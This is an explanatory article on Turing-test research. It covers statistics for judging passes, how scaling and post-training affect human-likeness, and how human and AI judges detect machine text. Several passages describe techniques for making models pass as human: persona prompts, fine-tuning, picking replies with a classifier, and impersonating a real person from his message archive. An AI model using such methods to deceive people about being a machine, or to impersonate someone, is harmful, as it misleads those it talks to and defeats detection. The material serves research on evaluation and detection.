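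Friends did less well in *Who are you?*, where 13 of 20 picked the real author over the machine. This was partly because players had to discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The experimenters chose these topics to prevent questions about things like past birthday presents, which would have ended the game at once. The judges also didn't know that one player might be a machine, and only 6 of the 20 said afterwards that they had suspected it.

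Friends found the task hard even when everyone was human. In 30 games between people who knew each other well, the judge correctly identified the real friend only 17 times when another friend was imitating them. Closeness seemed to help both judges and impersonators. In the closest group the impersonator won all three games, while in each of the next two closest groups the judge won all three. With ten groups this may be chance, but a close friend does know how to imitate someone as well as recognise them.

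Participants who described what seemed wrong with the machine mentioned too many emojis, the same greeting three times and a failure to object when someone called it incompetent. One judge who chose correctly had noticed the real author mention New Orleans, where the two had been to a bachelor party together. The machine was given the same exchange but did not follow up on it, which may be partly because its prompt told it to stay on topic.

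### How many games would settle it?

The Finnish result looks like a clear pass because the ratio is so close to zero, but the range of possible true values is wide. The ratios of the 36 judges, each scored as 1, 0 or −1, had a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.97. The standard error is 0.97/√36, or about 0.16. For a sample of this size, a 95% interval extends 2.03 standard errors on either side of the mean:

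0.03 ± 2.03 × 0.16 ≈ −0.30 to 0.36

If an undecided verdict counts as half right, a ratio *r* corresponds to an accuracy of (1 + *r*)/2, so the interval runs from 35% to 68%. The data are consistent with judges performing at chance, but also with judges being right two times in three, which would mean the machine was distinguishable from a human.

Suppose an experimenter wants to rule out a true accuracy of 55%, just five points above guessing. With *n* independent games, the observed accuracy has a standard deviation of about 0.5/√*n*. To exclude 55% in a one-sided test at the 5% level, the result must fall at least 1.645 standard deviations below it. If judges are in fact guessing, results centre on 50%, and four times in five they fall below a point 0.842 standard deviations above that. For the experiment to succeed four times in five, the two distances together must fit into the five-point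 gap:

(1.645 + 0.842) × 0.5/√*n* = 0.05

This gives √*n* ≈ 24.9 and *n* ≈ 619. The number of games needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so a larger gap needs far fewer games.

| True judge accuracy to rule out | Independent games needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 619 |
| 60% | 155 |
| 65% | 69 |
| 70% | 39 |

With 36 games, the Finnish test was slightly smaller than even the last row requires.

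The table is for a machine that wins exactly half its games in the long run. Less evidence is needed if the machine wins more often. In the 15-minute test, judges who faced LLaMa were right in only 67 of 151 games, which is enough to rule out a true accuracy of 55%. LLaMa's five-minute result among undergraduates doesn't rule that out.

Games must also be independent, but usually aren't quite, because one person judges several. If each judge gives *m* verdicts, and any two verdicts from the same judge have a correlation of ρ, the number of games needed grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With four verdicts per judge and a correlation of 0.1, the number rises from 619 to about 800.

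It takes far fewer games to detect a bad imitation than a good one. Restrepo Echavarría needed only ten because 90% is so far from the 50% expected from guessing. Small tests can miss moderate failures, so even several passes may hide a consistent advantage for the judges. Pooling results from tests with the same rules would be the easiest way to find it.

### What "routinely passed" would have to cover

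The existing evidence supports the narrow claim that several models, given a good persona prompt, can pass as human in typed English for up to 15 minutes with American judges who have no special training. The Finnish test provisionally extends this claim to Finnish. It provides little evidence of how models would do in Swahili or Quechua, or with new Finnish judges who have learnt to distrust slang.

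To show that models routinely pass, researchers would need to get that result with prompts fixed in advance, preferably including one that the model wrote itself. They should include judges who share a trade, a town or a hobby with the human witness, and report the number of exchanges as well as the time. They should also give the human witnesses a reason to help the judge. None of the experiments described here varied only the rewards, so nobody can yet say how much rewards affect the results.

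Anyone claiming that a model passed the test should also name the medium. *Human or Machine? (2026)* tested spoken conversation, and human judges classified about 73% of dialogues correctly. The study didn't include a typed version for comparison, so the figure doesn't measure how much hearing a voice helps judges. Still, the result means that a pass in text shouldn't count as a pass in spoken conversation.

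No one will test every combination of settings, because six conditions with two settings each make 64 versions of the test. At 619 games per version, a single model would need nearly 40,000 games, and its developer may withdraw it before they are finished. Starting with a hard version would be more practical. In that version, the judges would be insiders who know how models fail, and they would have an hour or more to question a machine and a fellow insider who wants to help them. A model that passed would usually pass easier versions too, but experimenters would still have to check, since the same persona can work much better on one group of judges than on another.

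## What makes a model better at passing, and how long can that continue?

A model's score in a Turing test depends on its size and training computation, the human text it learned from, the post-training that made it an assistant, and any prompt or fine-tuning that stops it from writing like an assistant. Scaling needs more and more chips, electricity and text, and these can't keep growing at today's pace for fifty years. A prompt takes almost no resources to write, and success in the short test has so far depended heavily on it. The long expert test probably depends more on the model's scale, training text and post-training.

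### Why scaling should help

Scaling makes a model better at predicting human writing, and a program that predicted human writing perfectly could also imitate it perfectly. In pretraining, the developer measures the model's loss, the average of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. The loss has two parts:

loss = *H* + *D*

*H* is the unpredictability of the writing itself. No model can remove it, because people don't always continue a sentence in the same way. *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Larger models trained on more text generally have a smaller *D*. If *D* reached zero in a Turing test, the model would imitate people perfectly and judges could only guess.

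Even before *D* reaches zero, it limits what a judge can do. Suppose a judge reads one conversation, which is equally likely to be with a person or with the model. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that no judge, however skilled, can be right more often than

½ + ½√(*nD*/2)

where *n* is the number of pieces of text the witness writes and *D* is the average gap per piece. If *D* is 0.001, the ceiling is 61% after 100 pieces (about 75 words) and 85% after 1,000. From 2,000 pieces onwards, the formula sets no limit at all. Small differences add up, so a long test requires much closer imitation than a short one. To keep the ceiling at 61% for 1,000 pieces, the model would need a *D* ten times smaller.

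Developers are still reducing the loss. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI published how its pretraining perplexity has improved over time. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so it falls as *D* falls. But developers measure loss on ordinary documents, while a judge sees how the model behaves as a witness, usually after post-training. A model can therefore get closer to human text on those documents without getting closer to human behavior as a witness.

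### Do larger models seem more human?

There is little direct evidence on whether larger models are better at passing, and the clearest comparison found no benefit from size. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine downloadable models by having each reply to real posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit in one sentence, as a particular user would. The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to separate the models' replies from real ones. An accuracy of 50% would mean that the classifier couldn't tell them apart.

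Eight of the nine models had roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. The ninth, Llama 3.1 70B, had 70 billion, but its replies were no harder to detect than those of the better smaller models, including Llama 3.1 8B.

Model size may not matter much for a one-sentence reply, because a model can write one convincingly without remembering what it said ten minutes earlier or handling a strange question. Longer conversations give a more capable model more chances to show its advantage. The study is also weak evidence about today's leading models, which are much larger than any of the nine.

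Newer models seem harder to recognise. *Beyond pass or fail* reports experiments with 3,824 people, based on short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding. Judges read a story and two written answers to a question about it, one by a person and one by a model. The score *d*′ measures how well they told the answers apart, with zero meaning they did no better than guessing. When judges had to pick out the AI's answer, *d*′ was 1.36 for GPT-4 and 0.77 for GPT-5. When they had to pick out the human's answer, it was 1.10 for GPT-4 and 0.27 for GPT-5.

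Human and model texts had also become more alike. A simple statistical model, using features such as length, typos and punctuation, separated human answers from GPT-4's with 98% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 93%. GPT-4's answers stood out mainly because they were too long, which was far less true of GPT-5's. The result shows that the models have become more human-like on this task, but not why, since shorter answers don't require a larger model and two generations can differ in their data and post-training as well as their size.

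### What post-training does to a model's manner

Post-training narrows the range of styles that a model learned in pretraining, because the developer rewards some replies more than others. In a common method, the developer maximises the reward but penalises the model for moving too far from its pretrained version. The ideal result is

new probability ∝ old probability × *e*^(*r*/β)

where *r* is the reward for a reply and β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model back. Suppose a casual reply and a polished one are equally likely after pretraining, and the polished one earns a reward higher by 2β. Post-training then makes the polished reply *e*² or about 7.4 times as likely as the casual one, raising its probability from 50% to 88%. If each reply is independent, the chance of four polished replies in a row rises from 6% to 60%. People do write polished sentences, but few do so every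 time, and a judge who sees several messages can notice the uniformity.

As this predicts, Pagan and colleagues found that pretrained versions of Llama, Mistral and Apertus were the hardest to detect, and that models post-trained to follow instructions were easier to detect. The comparison within Llama 3.1 is the most useful, because the study included the 8-billion-parameter model both before and after this training. Pagan and colleagues suggest that post-training adds regularities of style that make the text more machine-like.

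Assistant-like behavior also appeared in live conversations. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022) describes an online test in which judges compared a person with GPT-3.5 and identified the model every time. The clues included its refusal to answer questions about politics and its command of technical jargon in chemistry and physics. Post-training can encourage both, since companies have good reasons to want an assistant that is knowledgeable and careful about controversial subjects. Judges don't always identify a model without a persona, though. In one game from Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), a judge mistook LLaMa with the bare prompt for the human because its answers seemed more specific than the real person's.

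Post-training doesn't explain all the differences between models and people, so removing the assistant's manner would not be enough to make a model write like a person. Emotional tone and toxic language were among the most persistent differences in Pagan and colleagues' study. Two pretrained models, Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus, were among the models that differed from people on the most topics and emotions, although they were relatively hard for the classifier to detect.

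### How prompts and fine-tuning undo it

A persona prompt works because pretraining includes text by teenagers, lawyers and people arguing about football, and post-training only makes the assistant the default persona. When a prompt describes a bored 19-year-old who types in lower case, the model becomes more likely to produce text that such a person would write.

The San Diego results show why capability and human-likeness are different quantities. With the bare prompt, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa had almost the same win rate. The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate by 37 percentage points but LLaMa's by only 18. The 19-point difference has a standard error of about 7 if the games are independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4.5 was apparently better at playing a part, but this advantage appeared only with the persona prompt.

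Capability is what a model can do when someone directs it well. Human-likeness is how closely its messages match what judges expect from a person. More capability can raise human-likeness, as it did for GPT-4.5 with the persona, but it can also lower it if the model displays knowledge that few people have. The gap between the two may narrow as models become better at working out how a human would behave, as GPT-5.2 did when it wrote its own prompt for the Finnish test.

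Pagan and colleagues found that persona descriptions barely changed how detectable their models were and sometimes made them easier to detect. This appears to contradict the San Diego result, but the studies used different kinds of prompts and judges. Pagan and colleagues used GPT-4o to summarize a user's interests, usual topics and writing style from earlier replies, while the San Diego prompt concentrated on the impression a witness should make in a chat. A caricature may fool a human judge, who compares the witness with a stereotype, but a classifier trained on thousands of real replies can detect it.

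Examples of the user's writing worked better than descriptions. Adding ten of the user's own replies to the prompt typically lowered the classifier's accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant earlier posts by the same user lowered it by another 2 to 10. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of chosen texts. It helped most with post-trained models, which had an assistant's habits to undo, but it made some pretrained models easier to detect.

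The researchers then had each model write 20 replies and used another classifier to choose the one that looked most human. This usually reduced detection by a further 5 to 10 points, though never to 50%. The chosen replies were less similar in meaning to what the user had really written than replies chosen for similarity. Pagan and colleagues see a trade-off between sounding human and matching what a human meant. This may matter little in an ordinary Turing test, because most questions have many plausible answers and the judge doesn't know what the witness would really have said. It matters more when the machine has to imitate a particular person.

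### How far does personal data go?

The Personal Imitation Game in *Who are you?*, which asks judges to pick out someone they know, tested a model that had a great deal of text by and about the person it was imitating. The researchers built an impersonator of the paper's lead author from 434,085 messages in 4,637 conversations between 2013 and 2024, drawn from six services, including iMessage, Instagram and two dating apps. He had sent 38.9% of the messages, about 169,000. He also completed a 120-question personality test, described his writing style and spent an hour writing a 2,400-word autobiography.

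The team used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro without retraining it. Their software split the archive into passages of 500 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and searched for the 50 most relevant to the current chat. It added these to the prompt along with the autobiography and the profiles. A full prompt had about 31,000 tokens, 25,000 of them from old messages. If a message averages ten tokens, the archive had more than 4 million tokens, so each prompt contained less than 1% of it. The software also imitated a person's timing by waiting before each reply and typing at 40 words a minute.

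The judges had known the author for 2 to 13 years, but 7 of the 20 still picked the machine, which had no fine-tuning.

The model's mistakes suggest that the amount of data was not the main limit. It had learned the author's favourite expressions but overused them. One friend noticed that it said "let's gooooo" too early in a conversation, whereas the author usually saved it for the end. The model seldom used biographical facts, even when the archive contained relevant ones, and it once brought up an Egyptian temple in a New York museum for no apparent reason. It also repeated itself, even though it had been instructed not to. More messages would not necessarily have helped with these problems, but a better model or a better way of choosing passages might have.

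Other attempts support the same conclusion. *Who are you?* describes 19 studies of "digital twins", in which researchers gave models more than 500 survey answers from each participant. Across 164 outcomes, the twins' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the real person's, modestly better than those of a model with no information about the individual. The paper also describes IMPersona, a system that passed 44.4% of the time with judges who knew the target, but only after fine-tuning and with a structured memory of past messages. Fine-tuning seems to capture everyday style better, while searching old messages worked better for personal opinions in the Individual Turing Test.

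Few people could supply as much text as this author, and no archive contains everything his friends remember. This limit is less severe in the long expert test, because the machine can play an invented person whose past nobody can check. It would still need the unwritten knowledge that person should have, such as what a climber thinks about halfway up a wall, and more text from the general web may not provide it.

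### How long can computation and text keep growing?

The computing capacity available for AI is still growing very fast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means it doubles every nine months (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Older figures from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index show even faster growth in the computation used to train individual models. According to Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026), the index also found that datasets were doubling every eight months and the electrical power needed for training every year.

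These growth rates can't last until 2076. If a training run draws one gigawatt and the power needed doubles every year, in about 12 years a single run will need as much electricity as the whole world now generates. More efficient chips could postpone that date, but not by decades at this rate. Training computation also can't double every five months indefinitely while new capacity doubles every nine. If the largest run used 5% of the capacity added in a year, the largest run about four years later would need all of a year's new capacity.

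The supply of text is tighter. If developers have used only 1% of suitable human writing and datasets keep doubling every eight months, they would use all of it in less than seven doublings, or about four and a half years. If they have already used 10%, it would take a little over two years. The exact size of the stock hardly matters, because a tenfold error changes the date by only 27 months.

Some people in the industry think developers have already reached this limit. Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains its own models, said developers had used up essentially all human knowledge. TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'* also quotes Andrew Duncan of the Alan Turing Institute, who pointed to a paper suggesting that public data could run out by 2026. Models have nevertheless kept improving. In November 2026, Bogaart and colleagues reported that Anthropic's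 Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on Epoch AI's capabilities index, scoring above the earlier trend. Running short of new public text evidently doesn't stop models' general capability from improving, at least not immediately.

A shortage of human-written text may harm human-likeness more than skill at code or mathematics. Developers can fill the gap with synthetic data, which is text that models write, and for code or mathematics a program can check whether the answer is right. But synthetic conversation can pass on the habits that judges recognise as a machine's. Researchers at Oxford found that models which learn mainly from other models' output can gradually deteriorate, a process called model collapse. Human text is also becoming harder to collect freely. According to Exame's *Quanto custa treinar uma IA?* (2026), about 79% of large news sites now block the programs that AI companies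 use to collect text. Reddit earns around $60 million a year by selling access to its discussions. Forum discussions resemble a Turing test more than news articles do, so losing access to them, or paying a high price for it, would affect human-likeness more than their share of the training data suggests.

Private messages are probably the best remaining source of ordinary human conversation. In August 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search a user's Apple Messages, and critics objected that the other people in those conversations had not agreed to this. But searching messages for a user is different from training on them, and privacy law and public resistance could keep most private conversation out of pretraining.

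### Why time horizons don't convert into win rates

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) found that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that it now doubles about every 3.6 months and that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on the newer tasks.

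A 27-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task, not how long a model could pass as human. The model may finish the task much sooner. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Success in a Turing test depends instead on a judge's opinion and on the human competitor, and a correct answer can count against the machine.

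The scales also differ, because a time horizon can keep doubling while a perfect imitator's win rate stays at 50%. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but in the 15-minute Turing test it scored less than four points higher than LLaMa, a less capable model released about a year earlier. Chance could easily explain that gap. No one could have predicted such close scores from the two models' time horizons alone.

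The trend appears sound. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data, accounting for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could make them too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

Even within software and research, the horizon varies with the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That would correspond to a time horizon of around three hours, far below 27, though the comparison is inexact because the tasks and scoring differ. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmarks greatly overstate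 what AI can do in real, messy work. But OpenAI's agents also improved quickly, from 23% in March, so the disagreement is more about how capable agents are than about whether they are improving.

METR's newer tasks include some that require judgment, which is probably closer to what a witness needs in a long expert test. Progress on those tasks is less impressive. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations models designed for them useful, and that models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. One reason is that developers can easily reward a correct proof or a working program, but good judgment is hard to score automatically.

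Human-likeness falls in between. No program can determine for certain whether a reply sounds human, but a classifier can estimate it, as Pagan and colleagues showed when they used one to select from 20 replies. A developer could use such estimates as a reward in post-training. The model would learn to write replies that the classifier rates as human, which might or might not make it more convincing to a person.

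### What could stall by 2076?

Passing the short test requires no further progress in AI. Anyone with the necessary computers can run LLaMa-3.1-405B with a persona prompt, and if someone keeps a copy of its parameters, it will still produce the same kind of conversation in fifty years. Falling prices will make this easier. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. In the Personal Imitation Game, each reply cost only 3.9 cents, or about 55 cents for a typical game. The model would need a new persona from time to time, because slang and the events that people expect each other to know about change.

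Growth in public human text is likely to stall first, probably within a decade, and growth in computation will have to slow sometime in the years after. Neither slowdown would make existing models worse, and developers can still find better training methods. But forecasts that extend today's rates to 2076 have no basis. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double about 167 times in fifty years and reach a number of hours too large to be meaningful.

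Post-training depends more on what developers want than on their resources. A company could already train a model to write like an ordinary person, and a model without an assistant's manner might pass with only a bare prompt. Companies could instead make that manner harder to remove, especially if rules require their models to admit to being AI. Such rules would be hard to apply to models that people can download and fine-tune.

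A stall would matter most in the long expert test. If *D* stopped falling at 0.001, Pinsker's inequality would still imply that no judge could do much better than chance over 75 words, but it would put no limit on a judge's accuracy beyond about 1,500 words. A witness can easily write that much in a few hours. The conversation would then contain evidence that could identify the machine, and the result would depend on whether human judges could learn to find it.

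## Can judges and detection software keep up?

Whether a machine passes a Turing test depends as much on the judge as on the machine, so results over the next fifty years will depend on how quickly imitation and detection each improve. Longer tests should favour detection because small differences between human and machine responses add up, but only if the judge looks for the right clues and combines them correctly.

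### How clues add up

Suppose a judge gives every reply a score for how human it seems. Scores vary from reply to reply with a standard deviation of 1, and the person's replies score *d* higher on average than the machine's. After *n* exchanges with each witness, the person's total is ahead by *nd* on average. The difference between the totals has a standard deviation of √(2*n*), because both of them vary. If the judge picks the witness with the higher total, the probability of being right is

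Φ(*nd*/√(2*n*)) = Φ(*d*√*n*/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *d* = 0.2, the judge is right 56% of the time after a single exchange, 66% after 8 and 92% after 100.

| Signal per exchange (*d*) | Accuracy after 8 exchanges | Accuracy after 100 exchanges | Exchanges needed for 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 79% | 99.8% | 21 |
| 0.2 | 66% | 92% | 83 |
| 0.1 | 58% | 76% | 329 |
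| 0.05 | 54% | 64% | 1,314 |

Halving the signal quadruples the test length needed. At the pace of the 15-minute games in San Diego, a three-hour test would have about 130 exchanges. An ideal judge would then catch a machine with a signal of 0.2 about 95% of the time, but one with a signal of 0.05 only 66%.

The formula assumes that every exchange carries the same amount of evidence, that scores follow a bell curve, and that the judge forgets nothing. It also assumes that the clues are independent, which is the most doubtful assumption. Some people write stiffly from start to finish, so a tenth stiff reply adds little to the first nine. If any two scores for the same witness have a correlation of ρ, the probability becomes

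Φ(*d*√*n*/√(2(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)))

With *d* = 0.2 and a correlation of only 0.05, accuracy is 63% after 8 exchanges and 72% after 100, and it never exceeds 74%, however long the test lasts. A judge would gain more from new kinds of evidence than from more questions of the same kind.

The signal also depends on how the judge interprets the clues. If the machine uses more slang than the person, a judge who treats slang as proof of humanity has a negative *d*, and extra time lowers accuracy. At a *d* of −0.2, accuracy falls to 34% after 8 exchanges and 8% after 100. Judges who faced GPT-4.5 with its persona prompt were right in 27% of games after about four exchanges, which corresponds to a *d* of about −0.43.

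Experiments give the formula some support. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* describes a small live test in which 28 people judged Meta's Llama 3 70B with its safeguards disabled. Over 188 trials of up to eight exchanges, they detected the model more often as the conversation went on. People who only read finished conversations gained much less from longer ones. They couldn't follow up on a suspicious answer, so the additional text may have given them little new evidence.

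### Two bounds that seem to disagree

Researchers often measure a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a more machine-like score than a randomly chosen human text, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. A judge in a three-party test also compares a machine with a human, so any limit on AUROC also limits the judge's accuracy.

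Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved such a limit:

AUROC ≤ ½ + *TV* − *TV*²/2

*TV* is the total variation distance between human and machine text, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to the same set of texts. It runs from 0 for identical sources to 1 for sources that never overlap. The rate at which a detector wrongly flags human texts and the rate at which it misses machine texts must add up to at least 1 − *TV*. If *TV* is 0.1, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of human texts can catch at most 15% of machine texts. Averaging that ceiling over all false alarm rates gives the formula, which puts the best possible AUROC at about 0.6 when *TV* is 0.1. Sadasivan and colleagues also present some evidence that more advanced models produce text closer to human text, which would make detection harder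 over time.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept this limit but consider it too pessimistic in practice. Their example is a Twitter account that may be a bot. An investigator can collect many of its posts, and the distance that matters is the one between whole collections. For a large number *n* of independent samples, this distance is roughly

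*TV*ₙ ≈ 1 − *e*^(−*nC*)

where *C*, the Chernoff information, measures how easy the two sources are to tell apart. Unless the sources are identical, *C* is above zero and the distance approaches 1 as samples accumulate. In their theorem, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/δ², where δ is the distance for one sample. Halving δ therefore quadruples the number, just as halving *d* does in the formula for exchanges.

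The two results are compatible. Sadasivan and colleagues consider what happens as models improve and the amount of text stays fixed, while Chakraborty and colleagues consider collecting more text from the same model. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) traces the disagreement to the number and length of the texts, which are missing from the pessimistic argument. The optimistic result is more useful to a Turing test judge, who can ask another question, than to a teacher with a single essay.

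Both results describe the best possible detector, which knows exactly how likely each source is to produce any given text. Real judges and software have to estimate this from experience. The bounds therefore show how much evidence is available to them, not how well they will do.

### People and software on six tasks

Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) compared actual judges of both kinds in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap between humans and AI*, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in October. It is the final version of *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*

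The researchers collected 36,499 answers from 636 people and 37 AI agents on six tasks. In the language tasks, participants captioned a picture, gave a word associated with another word, or held a conversation. In the vision tasks, they named the main colour of an image, listed three objects in it, or looked at it while a device tracked their eyes. In 72,191 tests, 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges then decided whether answers came from a person or a machine. Most of the AI judges were support vector machines, simple classifiers that learn a boundary between two groups of examples.

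The human judges were barely better than chance. Averaged over human and machine answers, their accuracy was between 53% and 58% on every task. The classifiers did better on most of them:

| Task | People's answers recognised by human judges | Machine answers caught by human judges | People's answers recognised by AI judges | Machine answers caught by AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | 67% | 46% | 72% | 83% |
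| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 65% | 67% |
| Naming objects | 53% | 63% | 90% | 72% |
| Eye movements | 63% | 50% | 79% | 80% |

*Can You Spot the Bot?*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that the gap between AI and human judges in catching machines was widest in word association, where the AI judge caught 91% of the machine's words and human judges caught 47%. People beat the classifiers only in naming colours. They did not do so in conversation, even though they read the whole exchange and the classifier was given one sentence at a time.

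Human judges and detection software also got different results on which chatbots seemed human. When two AI agents talked to each other, human judges took BlenderBot, an older chatbot, for a person 67% of the time, compared with 64% for real people talking to each other. Yet BlenderBot was the easiest chatbot for the classifier to detect. A chatbot can evidently seem human to people even when its text contains statistical patterns that software can detect.

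The comparison was not quite fair, because the classifiers had trained on the researchers' collection of human and machine answers, while the human judges had no training. The researchers then gave people a short round of practice with feedback and retrained the classifiers on equally few examples. People did better at captions and colours, the classifiers did better at word association, objects and eye movements, and the two were about even at conversation. Much of the software's advantage therefore came from training on more examples than any person is likely to study.

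That practice doesn't always carry over to new machines. On models absent from their training, the classifiers still beat people at captions and word association but did slightly worse than people at conversation. This is a serious weakness for detection software in a Turing test, since the model being tested is usually the newest one.

### Is the evidence missing, or do judges miss it?

A judge may fail to tell a model from a person because the text contains no evidence or because the judge doesn't use the evidence in the text. *Beyond pass or fail* calls the first a failure of encoding and the second a failure of readout, and separates them by giving the same pairs of answers to people and to AI models. People had trouble telling GPT-5's answers from human ones even though a statistical model could do so 93% of the time, so most of the failure was in readout.

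GPT-5 was a far better judge than people. Its *d*′ was 2.09 when it had to pick out its own model's answer and 2.01 when it had to pick out the person's, against 0.77 and 0.27 for human judges. (This *d*′ is on a different scale from the *d* in the formula above.)

GPT-4 was a poor judge. It scored 0.79 when asked to find the AI's answer and −1.11 when asked to find the human's, so its choices in the second task were worse than random. In both tasks it tended to pick the longer answer, which was usually the AI's.

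People also relied on length, which helped them against GPT-4. They still gave it substantial weight against GPT-5, when it was no longer useful, and made little use of the clues that now worked best, dense punctuation and a lack of typing errors. The researchers suggest that people were using a rule they had learned from an earlier generation of chatbots.

GPT-5's success shows that a model can detect signs of machine writing that people miss. But GPT-5 was judging its own text, which it may recognise more easily than text from another company's model. It also wrote the answers without being told to imitate a person. A persona prompt that asks for typing errors would remove or even reverse one of the best clues, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could detect text from a machine told to imitate a person.

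GPT-5 would also be an unreliable teacher for human judges. It correctly named many of the features that influenced its verdicts, but was often wrong about whether they pointed to AI or a person. Its explanations listed detail, readability and an analytical tone as signs of AI, while its verdicts treated all three as signs of a person. Human judges could therefore learn the wrong cues from its explanations, even though they would do well if they followed its verdicts.

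### Models that unmask one another

The Generalized Turing Test can be run without human participants. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, define it for any two agents, A and B. B is the judge and talks to a hidden partner, which is equally likely to be another copy of B or A imitating B. A passes if B is right no more than ½ + ε of the time, where ε is a small tolerance. Turing's test corresponds to the case where B is human, since people are then both the judges and the ones being imitated.

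The researchers ran 2,160 trials with nine models that were available in April 2026. A model's fooling rate is the share of games in which it passed itself off as the judge's own model. Its accuracy as a judge covers both impostors and true copies. The overall score is the average of its fooling rate and its accuracy.

| Model | Fooling rate | Accuracy as judge | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
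| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 81.0% | 76.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.1% | 77.2% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7% | 55.0% | 72.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.5% | 68.0% | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.5% | 56.8% | 65.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.5% | 57.8% | 57.1% |
| Mistral Large | 49.5% | 44.8% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 39.5% | 51.3% | 45.4% |
| Ministral 8B | 38.0% | 51.0% | 44.5% |

The order is close to that of standard benchmarks, although the game has no fixed questions. Each fooling rate comes from only 200 to 230 games, so the order of the top three models is uncertain, but the gap between them and the smallest models is clear. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no relation between a model's ability to imitate people and its score on conventional measures. The two findings can both be true, because a machine imitating a strong model has to solve the problems that model can solve, while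 one imitating a person's captions or small talk does not.

GPT-5.4's results show that a model can be much better at imitating people than at detecting imitation. It was the best impostor by a wide margin, but as a judge it was only five points better than guessing. *Beyond pass or fail*, however, found that the two abilities improved together from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and raised the possibility that both come from a better grasp of human language.

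Extra turns made the good judges much more accurate. When Gemini imitated Claude Opus, Claude was right 40% of the time after one turn and 90% of the time after three or more. When Claude imitated Gemini, Gemini's accuracy rose from 20% to between 70% and 80% within five turns. Accuracy rose faster than expected from the formula for independent clues, perhaps because a good judge uses each answer to choose a better question. Ministral, the weakest model, did not become more accurate with extra turns when it judged Gemini.

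The models also questioned their partners differently from human judges. They asked about science, logic, coding or other areas of knowledge in about 63% of conversations, and probed their partner's identity or style in 88.5%. In recent tests with human judges, only about 3% of conversations touched on logic or maths.

A stereotype can mislead even a strong model, though. In one game, Claude Opus asked its partner whether it was exaggerating its Claude-like manner. The partner, Gemini playing the role of Claude, admitted that it was. Claude Opus took this candour as typical of Claude and wrongly concluded that its partner was Claude.

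An impostor can also prepare. In a variant of the game, the imitator could question a real copy of its target beforehand. Claude could usually recognise Gemini's impression of it without this practice, but not after Gemini had practised. In some other pairings, practice made the impression worse, apparently because the imitator copied the quirks of a single conversation and produced a caricature.

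Mitropolsky and colleagues suggest that developers might use the game for training, with imitators and judges improving in turn. If this worked for imitating human conversation, developers could use every advance in detection to improve the imitation. A detector would stay useful longest if the people running the test kept it secret from the people building the machine.

### Can people learn to spot AI text?

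People can become very good at recognising AI-written articles. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), readers labelled 300 non-fiction articles as human or AI. The majority vote of five readers who often used language models for writing was wrong about only one article. These five had no special training, and they did well even when a model had paraphrased the text or revised it to sound more human.

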